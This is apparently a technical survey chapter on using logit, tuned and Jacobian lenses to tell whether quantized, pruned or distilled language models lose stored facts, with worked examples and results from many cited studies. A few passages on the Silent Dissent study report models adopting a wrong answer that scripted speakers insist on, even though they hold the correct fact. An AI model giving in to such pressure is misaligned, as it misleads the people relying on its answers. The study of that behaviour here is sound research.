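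The underlying errors grew more evenly than the scores fell. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* found that the error in the weights, relative to their original size, increased steadily as precision fell from 8 to 2 bits. It also measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the original activations with the error that quantization adds. When two settings differed only in bit width, the one with the higher ratio kept more of its score in 98.3% of 177 comparisons. One continuous quantity can rank the settings, including the 2-bit ones, which favours a single scale of damage. However, a ranking can't rule out a sudden change somewhere along that scale.

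A steady increase in error can also cause a sudden drop in performance. The follow-up study found that errors can shrink, persist or grow as they pass through the layers, and that smaller models amplify them more. If each of 32 layers made the relative error 5% larger, it would be about five times as large at the end. At 10% per layer, it would be about 21 times as large. A modest difference in error growth per layer could therefore determine whether a model's answers still form.

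The point at which performance drops also varies. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) calls the move to 2 bits a "phase transition". At 2 bits, its models below 2 billion parameters failed on every task, but those with at least 4 billion kept some ability if each scale covered a smaller group of weights and the calibration sample was large enough. This supports the view that collapse is not tied to a particular bit width, though smaller groups use more memory. One 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, compared with an eighth of a bit for groups of 128.

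*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested another family of quantizers, called k-quants, on three Polish-focused models. The models were scored on 67 tasks that involved using software tools, and all three scores dropped sharply between 3 and 2 bits. The 7B model passed 46% of the tasks at 3 bits, about the same as the 45% it passed at 8 bits, and still passed 15% at 2 bits.

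Together, these studies support a mild and a severe regime with a steep transition between them, but they don't establish that the two are different kinds of failure. The curves and component measures are equally consistent with a single process in which error grows until it overwhelms the computation. The repair experiments are stronger evidence for a difference in kind, because repair helped at 4 bits but not at 2.

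A more direct test would track individual facts at settings between 3 and 2 bits, such as smaller quantization groups or a mix of 3-bit and 2-bit layers, and record the best rank each answer reaches at any layer. If some answers still reach the top few ranks while the others never get past the thousands, with few in between, collapse is a distinct event for each fact. If the whole distribution shifts gradually toward worse ranks, there is one kind of damage, and the two names refer to opposite ends of the same range.

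## Reading the curves of a pruned or distilled model

A quantized model keeps all its layers, so you can compare its layer 20 directly with layer 20 of the original. The same is true after pruning individual weights, neurons or attention heads. Removing whole layers breaks this match, and a distilled model (the "student") may have no layers that correspond to those of the larger model it learned from (the "teacher").

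### Matching layers after pruning

If a method removes layers 21 to 28 of a 32-layer model, the pruned model has 24 layers, and its layer 21 is the original layer 29. The simplest way to line up the two models' curves is to keep the original layer numbers and plot the pruned model's curve with a gap from 21 to 28.

Plotting the curves against the fraction of depth would be misleading here. If "Paris" enters the top ten after layer 20 in the original model, it also does so after layer 20 in the pruned one, because nothing before the cut has changed. But layer 20 is 63% of the way through the original model and 83% of the way through the pruned one, so the answer would seem to form much later in the pruned model. Fractions are more useful for comparing how much of each model a method removed. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) uses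 them to put models with 32 to 80 layers on one axis.

The unchanged layers also provide a check on the code, since the two curves should be identical up to the cut. This does not hold if the pruned model was trained further to repair the damage, a step Gromov and colleagues call healing.

If a method removes every layer after layer 24, the original model's answer curve shows the result, because the lens reading after layer 24 is exactly what the pruned model outputs. The pruned model will therefore get a fact wrong if the target token does not yet rank first at that layer, even though the layers it keeps are undamaged. Many methods also keep the last layer, and for those this prediction is only approximate.

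Another option is to match layers by similarity. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of examples. They removed half the layers of Llama3-8B and tested it on science questions. The pruned model's last layer most resembled layer 24 of the original when they compared averaged hidden states, but layer 9 when they compared hidden states at the token where the model chooses its answer. Original layer numbers don't depend on which hidden states are compared, so they are the safer default.

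### What happens when whole layers are removed

Deep layers can often be removed with little loss of multiple-choice accuracy. Gromov and colleagues looked for a run of layers whose input and output vectors pointed in similar directions, removed it, and finetuned the model to repair the damage. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat until they had removed about 20% of the layers in Qwen models, 35% in Mistral-7B and 45–55% in Llama-2 models, then fell sharply to chance. They suggest that the shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge.

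Shi and colleagues used the logit lens to examine this sudden drop. At each layer, they subtracted the logit of the highest-scoring wrong option from that of the correct one and averaged the result over many questions. In the original models, this margin became positive around layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Pruning only the layers after this transition reduced the margin but left it positive. When pruning reached the earlier layers, the margin stayed negative through the output. Models with a later transition tended to collapse after losing a smaller share of their layers (correlation −0.96).

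The procedure mostly removed later layers first, so the models had already lost many layers when it reached the earlier ones. Shi and colleagues therefore also removed single layers from an intact Llama3-8B. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, was 47.4% without layer 17 and 71.9% without layer 19. On two other tests, PIQA and BoolQ, removing layer 17 did no more harm than removing layer 19. So the layers just before the transition matter a great deal for some tasks but not all.

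Pruning lowers accuracy much more on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues, 2026) removed eight layers from each of three models without healing them. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and on the open questions of TriviaQA, with layers chosen by the more reliable of the paper's two best methods.

| Model | Layers removed | MMLU | TriviaQA |
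|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 36 | 71% → 67% | 47% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 66% → 52% | 64% → 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 of 48 | 71% → 66% | 63% → 22% |

In full-precision curves, the choice among four letters often settles many layers before an open answer does, which may be one reason for the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended results. Pruning layers in the upper half can therefore leave multiple-choice answers intact while removing the layers that complete open answers.

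A pruned model's score can depend on the format of the test, even when the questions are the same. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities of the options, accuracy fell sharply only if they removed one of the earliest layers. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops. The flat MMLU scores in Gromov and colleagues' study are therefore weak evidence that a pruned model can still recall facts without seeing the options.

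He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found a similar gap after removing the MLPs from eight layers of Mistral-7B. Accuracy fell from 62.1% to 59.1% on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and from 27.9% to 2.0% on the open questions of NQ-Open. They argue that softmax amplifies small changes in the logits, and that the resulting errors build up as the model generates text. But softmax preserves the order of the logits, so if a model always picks its top token, pruning can change that choice only by changing which token has the highest logit. A simpler part of the explanation is that each token of an open answer has to score higher than the rest of the vocabulary, while a multiple-choice answer has to score higher than only a few other options.

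Some pruned models also stop generating coherent text. In one example from He and colleagues, a Qwen model without eight of its MLPs answered a math problem with "your and your and your". An accuracy score would count the correct answer as lost even if the model still encoded it. Reading the target token's rank at the end of the prompt, before the model generates any text, avoids part of this problem.

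Lenses can also help choose which layers to remove. A standard score, Block Influence, measures how much a layer changes the direction of the residual vector, and the layers that change it least are marked for removal. Lemoi and colleagues instead measured this change after using the Jacobian lens to map the layer's input and output to final-layer coordinates. With eight layers removed, average accuracy across a range of tasks was higher with their method than with Block Influence: 44.7% versus 38.2% for Qwen, 37.9% versus 30.9% for Llama, and 50.6% versus 31.3% for Gemma. The unpruned models scored between 55.7% and 60.0%.

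The improvement was largest for Gemma because Block Influence had selected some of its layers between 20 and 28 for removal. These layers changed the vector's direction only slightly, but readable predictions first appeared there, and removing one layer could raise perplexity up to twentyfold. However, using the lens to rank layers only by the size of their mapped updates gave worse accuracy than Block Influence in all three models.

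### Faded answers and opposed answers

When the probability of the correct answer falls, the model may have lost its preference for that answer, or it may now favour a particular wrong one. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found both outcomes in twelve pruned versions of the smallest GPT-2. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the attention heads or the MLP neurons, chosen at random or by the size of their weights, and did not train the models afterwards.

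In a typical prompt from the main test, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". Earlier research identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 uses for this task, including "name movers" that copy the correct name to the last position. The table gives the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's, averaged over 300 sentences, and the share of sentences where the correct name scored higher.

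| What was pruned | Mean logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.94 | 94.8% |
| 70% of heads, by weight size | −0.11 | 47.9% |
| 70% of neurons, at random | −0.04 | 47.9% |
| 30% of neurons, by weight size | −2.48 | 17.7% |

The two models with 70% pruning scored the names almost equally, while the model with 30% pruning scored the wrong one much higher. That model still had all 26 heads, but direct logit attribution showed that the name movers' combined contribution to the logit difference had changed from +3.58 to −1.10. One name mover gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the correct one. The heads could still copy a name, but the damaged vectors they read led them to the wrong one.

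Removing more neurons by weight size brought accuracy back towards chance, to 33.7% at 50% pruning and 42.2% at 70%. Perplexity was a poor guide to this failure. The model that preferred the wrong name had a perplexity of 74.6. A model with 30% of its heads removed at random had a higher perplexity, 140.1, but got 36.4% of the sentences right.

It is unclear why the mildest neuron pruning had this effect. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute it to the loss of the neurons with the largest weights, but they describe their method as removing those with the smallest, so either the explanation or the description must be wrong.

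A curve that tracks only the target token can look the same in both kinds of failure, as these made-up final-layer readings show.

| Model | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Rank of "Mary" | Mary − John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.08 |
| Faded answer | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Opposed answer | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2 | −1.95 |

The probability and rank of "Mary" are identical in the two failures, so only the comparison with "John" distinguishes them. Factual prompts rarely contain an obvious competing answer, so the researcher has to supply one. For capitals, a good choice is the country's best-known non-capital city, such as Sydney for Australia. It also helps to check the spread of the logit differences, since an average near zero could hide strong preferences in both directions.

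Faumi and Sumanathilaka used the logit lens on 500 prompts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and measured how often the correct next token ranked first at each layer. They counted a pruned model as diverging at the first layer where its accuracy was significantly lower than the original's, by more than five percentage points. Eight of the twelve models diverged at layer 6, counting from zero, and none diverged earlier. The three models with heads removed by weight size diverged later, at layers 7 or 9. The researchers did not use the logit lens on the name task, so we don't know at which layer the preference reversed there.

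The first six layers may still have been damaged. Random pruning removed the same share of heads or neurons from every layer, including the first, and the lens can miss early damage, as it can after quantization. However, a comparison of internal vectors suggests that the early damage was fairly mild. CKA similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, was at least 0.90 over the first four layers of every pruned model but between 0.26 and 0.85 over the last four.

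The results may not carry over to factual recall, because they come from one small model and two narrow tasks. In the second task, GPT-2 had to complete a year so that it was later than another year in the prompt, a task that depends mainly on the model's MLPs. Removing 30% of neurons by weight size cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of attention heads the same way cut it to 66.1%. The most harmful kind of pruning therefore depends on which components the task uses most.

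### Near misses in the final ranking

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, examined how far the correct answer falls when a pruned model gets a question wrong. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B using Wanda, which selects weights by their size and the activations they multiply. They asked 200 questions in each of nine languages, both as open questions and as multiple choice, and tracked the ones the original model got right in both formats.

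After pruning, the model failed to write the answer to about 28% of these questions but still gave it a higher score than the three wrong options. The share ranged from 12% in English to 50% in Bengali. In those cases, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 among the 151,936 tokens in the pruned model's vocabulary. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median rank was 17.

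The rank of 3.5 covers only lost answers to questions that the pruned model still got right as multiple choice, so we would expect it to be fairly high.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a broader search could find the missing answers. On 100 questions per language, the pruned model gave 560 wrong answers when it always chose its top token. Beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once, found the correct answer in 20.2% of these cases with five beams, and drawing ten random samples found it in 30.2%. Over five repetitions of the sampling test, sampling found the correct answer for an average of 31.4% of the pruned model's failures and 19.5% of the original model's, so pruning seems to produce an unusual number of near misses.

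These figures are upper limits on what a user could recover, because the user would have to recognize the correct answer among the candidates. They also vary widely by language. Sampling recovered 59% of the failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Bengali also had the largest share of answers that the model could identify only in multiple choice, so a model that picks the right option may not be close to producing the answer itself.

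Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about lost knowledge. Each prompt included a passage to answer from, so the model did not have to recall the fact from its weights. The first token also does little to identify some answers. In the main example, the original model dated the discovery of the Azores to "Around 1427" and the pruned model to "the 15th century", which is also correct but less precise. The first token of the reference answer still ranked third, but neither "Around" nor the first piece of a year identifies 1427.

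These near misses would fit signal degradation, but the ranks come only from the final layer. We can't tell from them whether the correct answer ranked first until a late layer or never ranked first at all. Running the lens on the same questions would help distinguish these cases.

In pruned Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion parameters, however, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as open accuracy, so the answers were often lost in both formats. Size alone does not explain this, because the small model Phi-3-mini still showed a large gap between the formats.

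### What a distilled model can be compared with

A student with fewer layers than its teacher has no original layer numbers to keep, so fraction of depth is the usual substitute. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, match student layer $\ell_S$ to teacher layer

$$\ell_T = \mathrm{round}\left(\ell_S \times \frac{L_T}{L_S}\right)$$

where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the numbers of layers in the student and the teacher. With a 12-layer student and a 48-layer teacher, student layer 6 corresponds to teacher layer 24. This is only a convention, because ordinary distillation does not require the student to do the same work at the same relative depth.

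In an example from Dhakal and colleagues, a small GPT-2 student's lens readings differed markedly from its teacher's in the hidden layers but were similar at the last layer. A student's curve can therefore look unusual even when the student has learned the answer well. Dhakal and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's lens readings at several layers, which improved their answers to written instructions. This training should make a student's curves resemble the teacher's, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the student recalls facts in the same way.

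The comparison is easier when the student keeps the original model's layers. *LoOPSD* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the outputs of a version of itself that repeats some layers. It then compared the student with the original model on the same logic problems, using the original output head for both. Their readings were similar in the early layers, and the student's gains appeared in the later ones.

A student may also have missed a fact during training. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) sorted factual examples by how uncertain the teacher was. On the most uncertain examples, the teacher gave the correct token less probability, which weakened the training signal. Distilled students also fell furthest behind students trained by ordinary next-token prediction on these examples. A model of the same size trained without a teacher is therefore a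 useful second baseline. If it recalls a fact that the distilled student does not, the student's size is unlikely to be the problem.

The curves in *Density Field State Space Models* (Shinde, 2026) are hard to interpret because they have no teacher baseline. Shinde distilled Mamba-2 1.3B into a version that stores most of its main weights in 1 bit each, with small 8-bit corrections. Mamba models replace attention with a fixed-size state that carries information from token to token, but the logit lens still works on their layers. Perplexity rose from 14.3 in the teacher to about 49 in the student.

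For "The capital of France is", the rank of "Paris" worsened over the first 12 of the student's 48 layers, then improved rapidly and stayed between 2 and 5 from layer 35 onwards. Capitals in general levelled off at ranks 3 to 5 and never reached first place. These curves resemble those of an answer that forms too weakly to rank first, but Shinde reports that the 16-bit teacher did not rank city names first either, and attributes this to the model's size. Without the teacher's rank curves, we cannot tell whether compression worsened the ranks at which capitals levelled off.

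The prompt may also explain part of the plateau. In the later layers, the student's top predictions for such prompts included "located", a reasonable continuation that could keep "Paris" out of first place. Running the same prompts through the teacher would test both explanations. The two models have the same number of layers, so it would be simple to compare them layer by layer.

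## Checking whether the lens is misreading the model

The answer curves in the previous sections depend on the assumption that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last layer. Training fits the final normalization and unembedding to the last layer's output, but the logit lens applies them to vectors from earlier layers. When the coordinates differ, as in the imagined GPT-2 with rotated vectors, the lens can miss an answer that the model has. A lower curve in a compressed model may therefore mean that a layer holds less information, or that it holds the same information in a different form.

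### The same information in different coordinates

In the three-token example, the entries of the residual stream stood for "Paris", "Rome" and "the", and the state (2.0, 0.5, 0.8) gave "Paris" a probability of 0.80. Suppose a middle layer holds the same numbers with the first two swapped, giving (0.5, 2.0, 0.8). The lens now gives "Rome" a probability of 0.80 and "Paris" about 0.08, the lowest. Swapping them back restores the 0.80 for "Paris".

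If the stream is (0.5, 2.0, 0.8), a later layer can swap the first two values by adding (1.5, −1.5, 0). The stream becomes (2.0, 0.5, 0.8) and the model answers "Paris". Before that layer, the logit lens shows "Rome" because it leaves out the update.

A model that had really confused the two capitals would give the same reading, so it takes several prompts to tell the cases apart. If the layer exchanges the entries for every prompt, the French prompt reads as "Rome" and the Italian prompt as "Paris", and swapping the entries back corrects both. If the model has lost only France's capital, both prompts read as "Rome", and the same swap corrects the first but makes the second wrong. Fitted lenses use the same idea, because fitting one means finding a single map that works across many prompts.

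Compression could change the coordinates a model uses without removing any information. Further training is the most likely cause, since it can change how the middle layers of a pruned or low-bit model represent an answer while the later layers adapt to the change. Rounding alone gives the later layers no chance to adapt. GPTQ is designed to keep each layer close to the original, so the later layers still depend on the original coordinates. If rounding moved "Paris" to a new direction, those layers would probably fail to use it, and the model would get the fact wrong even though the information was still in the stream. A map that recovers the answer from such a state shows that the information survived, but the model may have no way to use it.

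Rounding can also shift all of a layer's vectors by a similar amount. Adding 1.5 to the third entry of (2.0, 0.5, 0.8) lowers "Paris" to 0.39 and raises "the" to 0.54, and the same shift would raise "the" for every other capital too. This is easy to test without a fitted lens. The average difference between the compressed and full-precision vectors on unrelated text gives an estimate of the shift. Subtracting this estimate from the compressed model's vectors before applying the lens shows how much of the drop the shift explains. Both models must use the same coordinates, so any known rotation has to be undone first.

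### Where the logit lens has failed

The coordinate problem showed up soon after the lens became popular. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, nostalgebraist found in 2021 that the lens extracted little from the GPT-Neo models. He tried running the last layer on each intermediate vector before decoding it, which helped only partly. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, no sensible predictions appeared before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. For "The capital of France is", the lens would then show "is" as the top token through most of the network.

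The study also measured a subtler problem, which it called bias. At each layer, it averaged the lens's probabilities over a large amount of text, which gives the overall share of probability that each token receives. It then compared this average $\bar p_\ell$ with the average $\bar p_L$ of the model's real output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_L \,\|\, \bar p_\ell) = \sum_v \bar p_L(v) \log_2 \frac{\bar p_L(v)}{\bar p_\ell(v)}$$

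The divergence is zero when the two averages are identical. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers, so the lens's average token probabilities were very different from those of the model's own output. By comparison, the divergence between the outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models was 0.0068 bits, which means their average token probabilities were almost identical despite the difference in size.

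These results come from models released in 2022 or earlier, and later studies have obtained sensible logit lens readings from the upper layers of Llama and Qwen models. The bias measurement is still worth repeating for each new pair of models, since it needs only ordinary text. If compression increases the bias at layer 20, a lower reading for "Paris" there may reflect a general distortion rather than a lost fact.

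The study offers two explanations for the failures. First, the updates that the lens leaves out may not average to zero, so the model can come to rely on their average as a constant correction. Second, the outliers in the residual stream differ between layers. In Pythia-12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation between vectors. When these two are removed, the pattern of variation still changes gradually with depth.

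An outlier can distort the probability without changing the ranking. Suppose the example state has a fourth entry that the unembedding ignores. When this entry is 0, "Paris" has a probability of 0.85. When it is 20, the final normalization shrinks the other three entries and the probability falls to 0.40, although "Paris" still ranks first. If compression changes an outlier that later layers would have removed, the probability curve can therefore shift without any change in the rank curve. A large drop in probability with no change in rank is a reason to check the outliers before concluding that the answer has weakened.

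### False signs of loss and survival

A coordinate mismatch makes retained knowledge look lost. The best protection is to check that the lens can find answers the compressed model demonstrably has, using the robust subset as a positive control. If "Madrid" ranks in the thousands until the last layer on a prompt the compressed model answers correctly, the lens cannot read the earlier layers well, and a similar curve for a lost "Paris" is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. If most retained answers become readable by layer 22 and the lost ones don't, the contrast is more informative, provided the two groups match in the ways described earlier.

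Even a good lens can miss a fact that the model has stored but isn't using. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) asked language models questions such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The models had to identify the country, Spain, which no one in the conversation named. In one control, a coordinator told the model which wrong answer to give. In three of the four models, signs of the correct country almost vanished from the readings, although the weights had not changed and the same models had just answered correctly. A model that has been given its answer may not need to work out the country. So a reading near zero doesn't establish that the weights have lost a fact, because the model may not have retrieved it on that prompt.

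Knowledge can also appear to survive when the target ranks high for reasons unrelated to the fact. The simplest reason is word frequency. Gupta and colleagues found that a handful of very common tokens dominate the early layers, so an answer that is itself a common word can rank high there just because it is common. A rare answer that ranks first very early is also weak evidence of recall, even if it happens to be right, because such early guesses rarely last. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, when the top guess after the first layer was outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens, it almost always changed by the last layer.

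An answer can also rank high because it is associated with the subject or fits the relation, even if the model has lost the specific fact. If "Paris" ranks above the control token "Rome", this suggests that information about France has reached the last position, but a loose association between "Paris" and "France" could also produce this ranking. If "Paris" also ranks above "Lyon", which is French but not the capital, this suggests that the relation affects the ranking too. "Paris" should rank above both before its high rank counts as evidence for the fact. Using more pairs of competitors makes the test less dependent on how common these names are.

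### The tuned lens

The tuned lens tries to correct the coordinates with a separate map for each layer:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate or stretch the residual vector or mix its entries, and the vector $b_\ell$ adds a constant. In the example with exchanged entries, an $A_\ell$ that swaps the first two entries, with $b_\ell$ set to zero, returns "Paris" to 0.80. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ as zero, which makes the tuned lens the same as the logit lens.

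Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the map to minimize the average KL divergence from the model's own final distribution:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}\big) \right]$$

The map is trained to match the model's predictions, whether or not they are correct, so training does not reward the map for storing a fact that the model gets wrong.

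*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* used 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Residual vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so one map has about 17 million parameters. Maps for its first 31 layers have about 520 million, close to the number in the model's unembedding. Fitting the maps requires the model's internal vectors and outputs but not gradients through its layers, which makes the method practical for quantized models.

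The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens in every model family the study tested, with much less bias. A map trained for one layer also usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss of accuracy, which suggests that the maps correct a gradual drift in coordinates and do not depend on quirks of a single layer. Removing the directions that most affected the lens's readings also tended to change the model's own output disproportionately.

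The tuned lens may skip the intermediate steps that matter for studying lost facts, because it is trained to match the final output from early layers. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it skips them more aggressively than the logit lens. Suppose the compressed model's top answer is "Paris" at layer 20 and switches to "Lyon" at layer 28. If earlier vectors already contain clues of the switch, a tuned lens can learn to show "Lyon" at layer 20. The correct answer would then appear to have lost its lead earlier than it did, or never to have led.

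The constant $b_\ell$ causes a different problem. If a layer has little information about the next token, the map can do no better than reproduce the average output, which favours common tokens. A curve near the target's level in this average output shows almost nothing about the fact. Plotting the target on unrelated prompts shows this baseline, as it does for default guesses.

### The Jacobian lens

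Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and this one records how much each entry of a final residual vector would change after a small change to each entry of an earlier one. As Barez and colleagues set it out, the lens averages this matrix over prompts and token positions, then uses it to map intermediate vectors into final-layer coordinates:

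$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell^{\text{Jacobian}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the intermediate vector, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. If the later layers always exchange the first two entries of the example state, the derivative is

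$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying (0.5, 2.0, 0.8) by it restores (2.0, 0.5, 0.8).

Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens isn't trained on the model's final predictions, so it is less likely to show them too early. But it averages over effects on later positions as well as the next token, so a high rank for "Paris" can mean that the current vector makes the model more likely to produce "Paris" somewhere in the following text. The lens could therefore rank "Paris" high when a compressed model is about to write "a city called Paris", even though the model isn't close to giving "Paris" as the next token.

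The lens works best in the middle of the network. Barez and colleagues put this range at about 38–92% of the depth for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier readings are noisy, and later ones are close to the final output. The range has to be found separately for other models, but a flat Jacobian curve in the first third of a network is poor evidence of knowledge loss.

A single matrix can only approximate what the later layers do. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) showed that if the intermediate vectors followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the averaged final vectors. In practice, there is one error because the later layers are not linear and another because the vectors are not normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output, which helps explain why the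 lens fails in early layers.

An example with a single number $h$ shows how the second error arises. If the later layers compute $h^3$, the derivative is $3h^2$. When $h$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the best linear slope are both 3. When $h$ is always either −1 or 1, $h^3$ equals $h$, so the best slope is 1. The average derivative is still 3, so the lens would overstate the signal threefold.

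Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to using the normal distribution as a guide, because real residual vectors contain extreme outliers. They also point out that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. In the simplest case, a direction raises the score for "Paris" in one context and lowers it equally in another. The average effect is zero, so the lens doesn't show a direction that matters in both contexts.

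Their analysis found that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, steady across later tokens and similar across contexts. This is a concern when studying factual recall, because the effect of stored information can depend on the context. For example, information about France should make "Paris" more likely when the prompt is about its capital and "euro" more likely when the prompt is about its currency. The lens may read "Paris" well once the model has selected it, but miss the information the model used to select it.

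Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the derivative's strength. When they averaged over only the strongest 20% of pairs, their score for reading known intermediate concepts rose from 18.7 to 22.1. The choice of positions is therefore another setting to keep the same when comparing models.

Ni and Zou tested the Jacobian lens on facts that a model uses without stating. They had several scripted speakers insist on a wrong answer, then looked for the unstated country, city or university in the models that adopted that answer. The table shows how much more often the correct country, city or university ranked in the top 100 than an unrelated one, averaged over selected layers.

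| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The Jacobian lens's advantage depends partly on the threshold. When Ni and Zou compared the ranks directly, the advantage disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B, and the logit lens did slightly better in Gemma. The logit lens had ranked the correct answer above the unrelated one, but mostly outside the top 100. A top-10 or top-100 curve can therefore be near zero even when the target ranks well above a control token, so the full ranks are worth keeping. Ni and Zou had also chosen the layers for Qwen3.6-27B partly because the Jacobian lens did better there on other data.

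### How the fitting text affects the reading

Both fitted lenses depend on the text used to estimate their maps. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom. They then applied two Jacobian lenses to the same vector at layer 26. The lens fitted on English text gave "London" as the top token, while the one fitted on Chinese text gave the Chinese name.

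They then compared lenses on 80 prompts in Ministral-3-8B, using 100 texts for each lens. The table shows how often two lenses had different top tokens.

| Fitting texts | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Two sets of English texts | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two sets of Chinese texts | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

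The large gap between the first row and the others shows that the language matters far more than the choice of texts within a language. English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87% of prompts in Qwen, even though the two languages share a script.

This effect could be mistaken for knowledge loss if the two models' lenses are fitted on different texts. Suppose a researcher downloads a lens fitted on English text for the full-precision model and fits a new one on multilingual text for the compressed model. The probability of "Paris" may then fall only because the second lens gives more probability to the city's name in other languages. Fitting both lenses on the same texts removes this difference. Adding the probabilities of equivalent names across languages is a further check, as it is for alternative English names.

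The choice of texts used to fit the lens matters less when the language stays the same. Ni and Zou refitted the Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-4B on dialogue, a mixture of texts, and Wikipedia articles, and their measure changed by about 0.02 or less. They measured whether a specific entity reached the top 100, which is less sensitive to changes in the lens than whether two lenses agree on the top token. The result suggests that target ranks are fairly stable, but small differences between individual facts may still be unreliable.

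The top token can also depend on the type of lens. He and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens and a ridge map, a regularized linear map related to the tuned lens, on the same English text. Both are meant to correct the same coordinate problem, but in Qwen their top tokens differed on 92% of prompts at layer 21 and 49% at layer 29.

Fitting a Jacobian lens is slow. It took He and colleagues about 11 hours on one Nvidia A40 graphics processor to fit one for Qwen3.5-9B with 100 prompts, and they estimate about 110 hours for the roughly 1,000 prompts in the original recipe. Comparing two models doubles the time, and repeating the fits to measure noise adds more.

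Quantized activations are another problem for this lens. Rounding is a staircase function, so its derivative is zero except at the steps, where it is undefined. Ordinary differentiation through such a model would give a useless Jacobian, and if a smooth approximation replaces the rounding, the lens describes a slightly different model. Weight-only quantization avoids this problem because the rounded weights are constants.

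### Fitting before or after compression

A researcher can fit a lens on the full-precision model, on the compressed model, or on each separately, and the choice changes which question the researcher is asking. Fitting one lens on each model gives four possible readings, since either lens can be applied to either model.

| Vectors from | Lens fitted on | What the reading tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Full precision | How the original model normally forms the answer |
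| Compressed | Full precision | Whether the answer is still in the form that the original model used |
| Compressed | Compressed | Whether the answer is readable in the compressed model's own coordinates |
| Full precision | Compressed | Whether the new lens also reads the original vectors, or suits only the compressed ones |

The fairest first comparison applies the full-precision model's lens to both models, because any difference must then come from the vectors. If "Paris" is still readable in the compressed model, the information has survived in roughly its original form. If "Paris" is no longer readable, the information or its coordinates may have changed.

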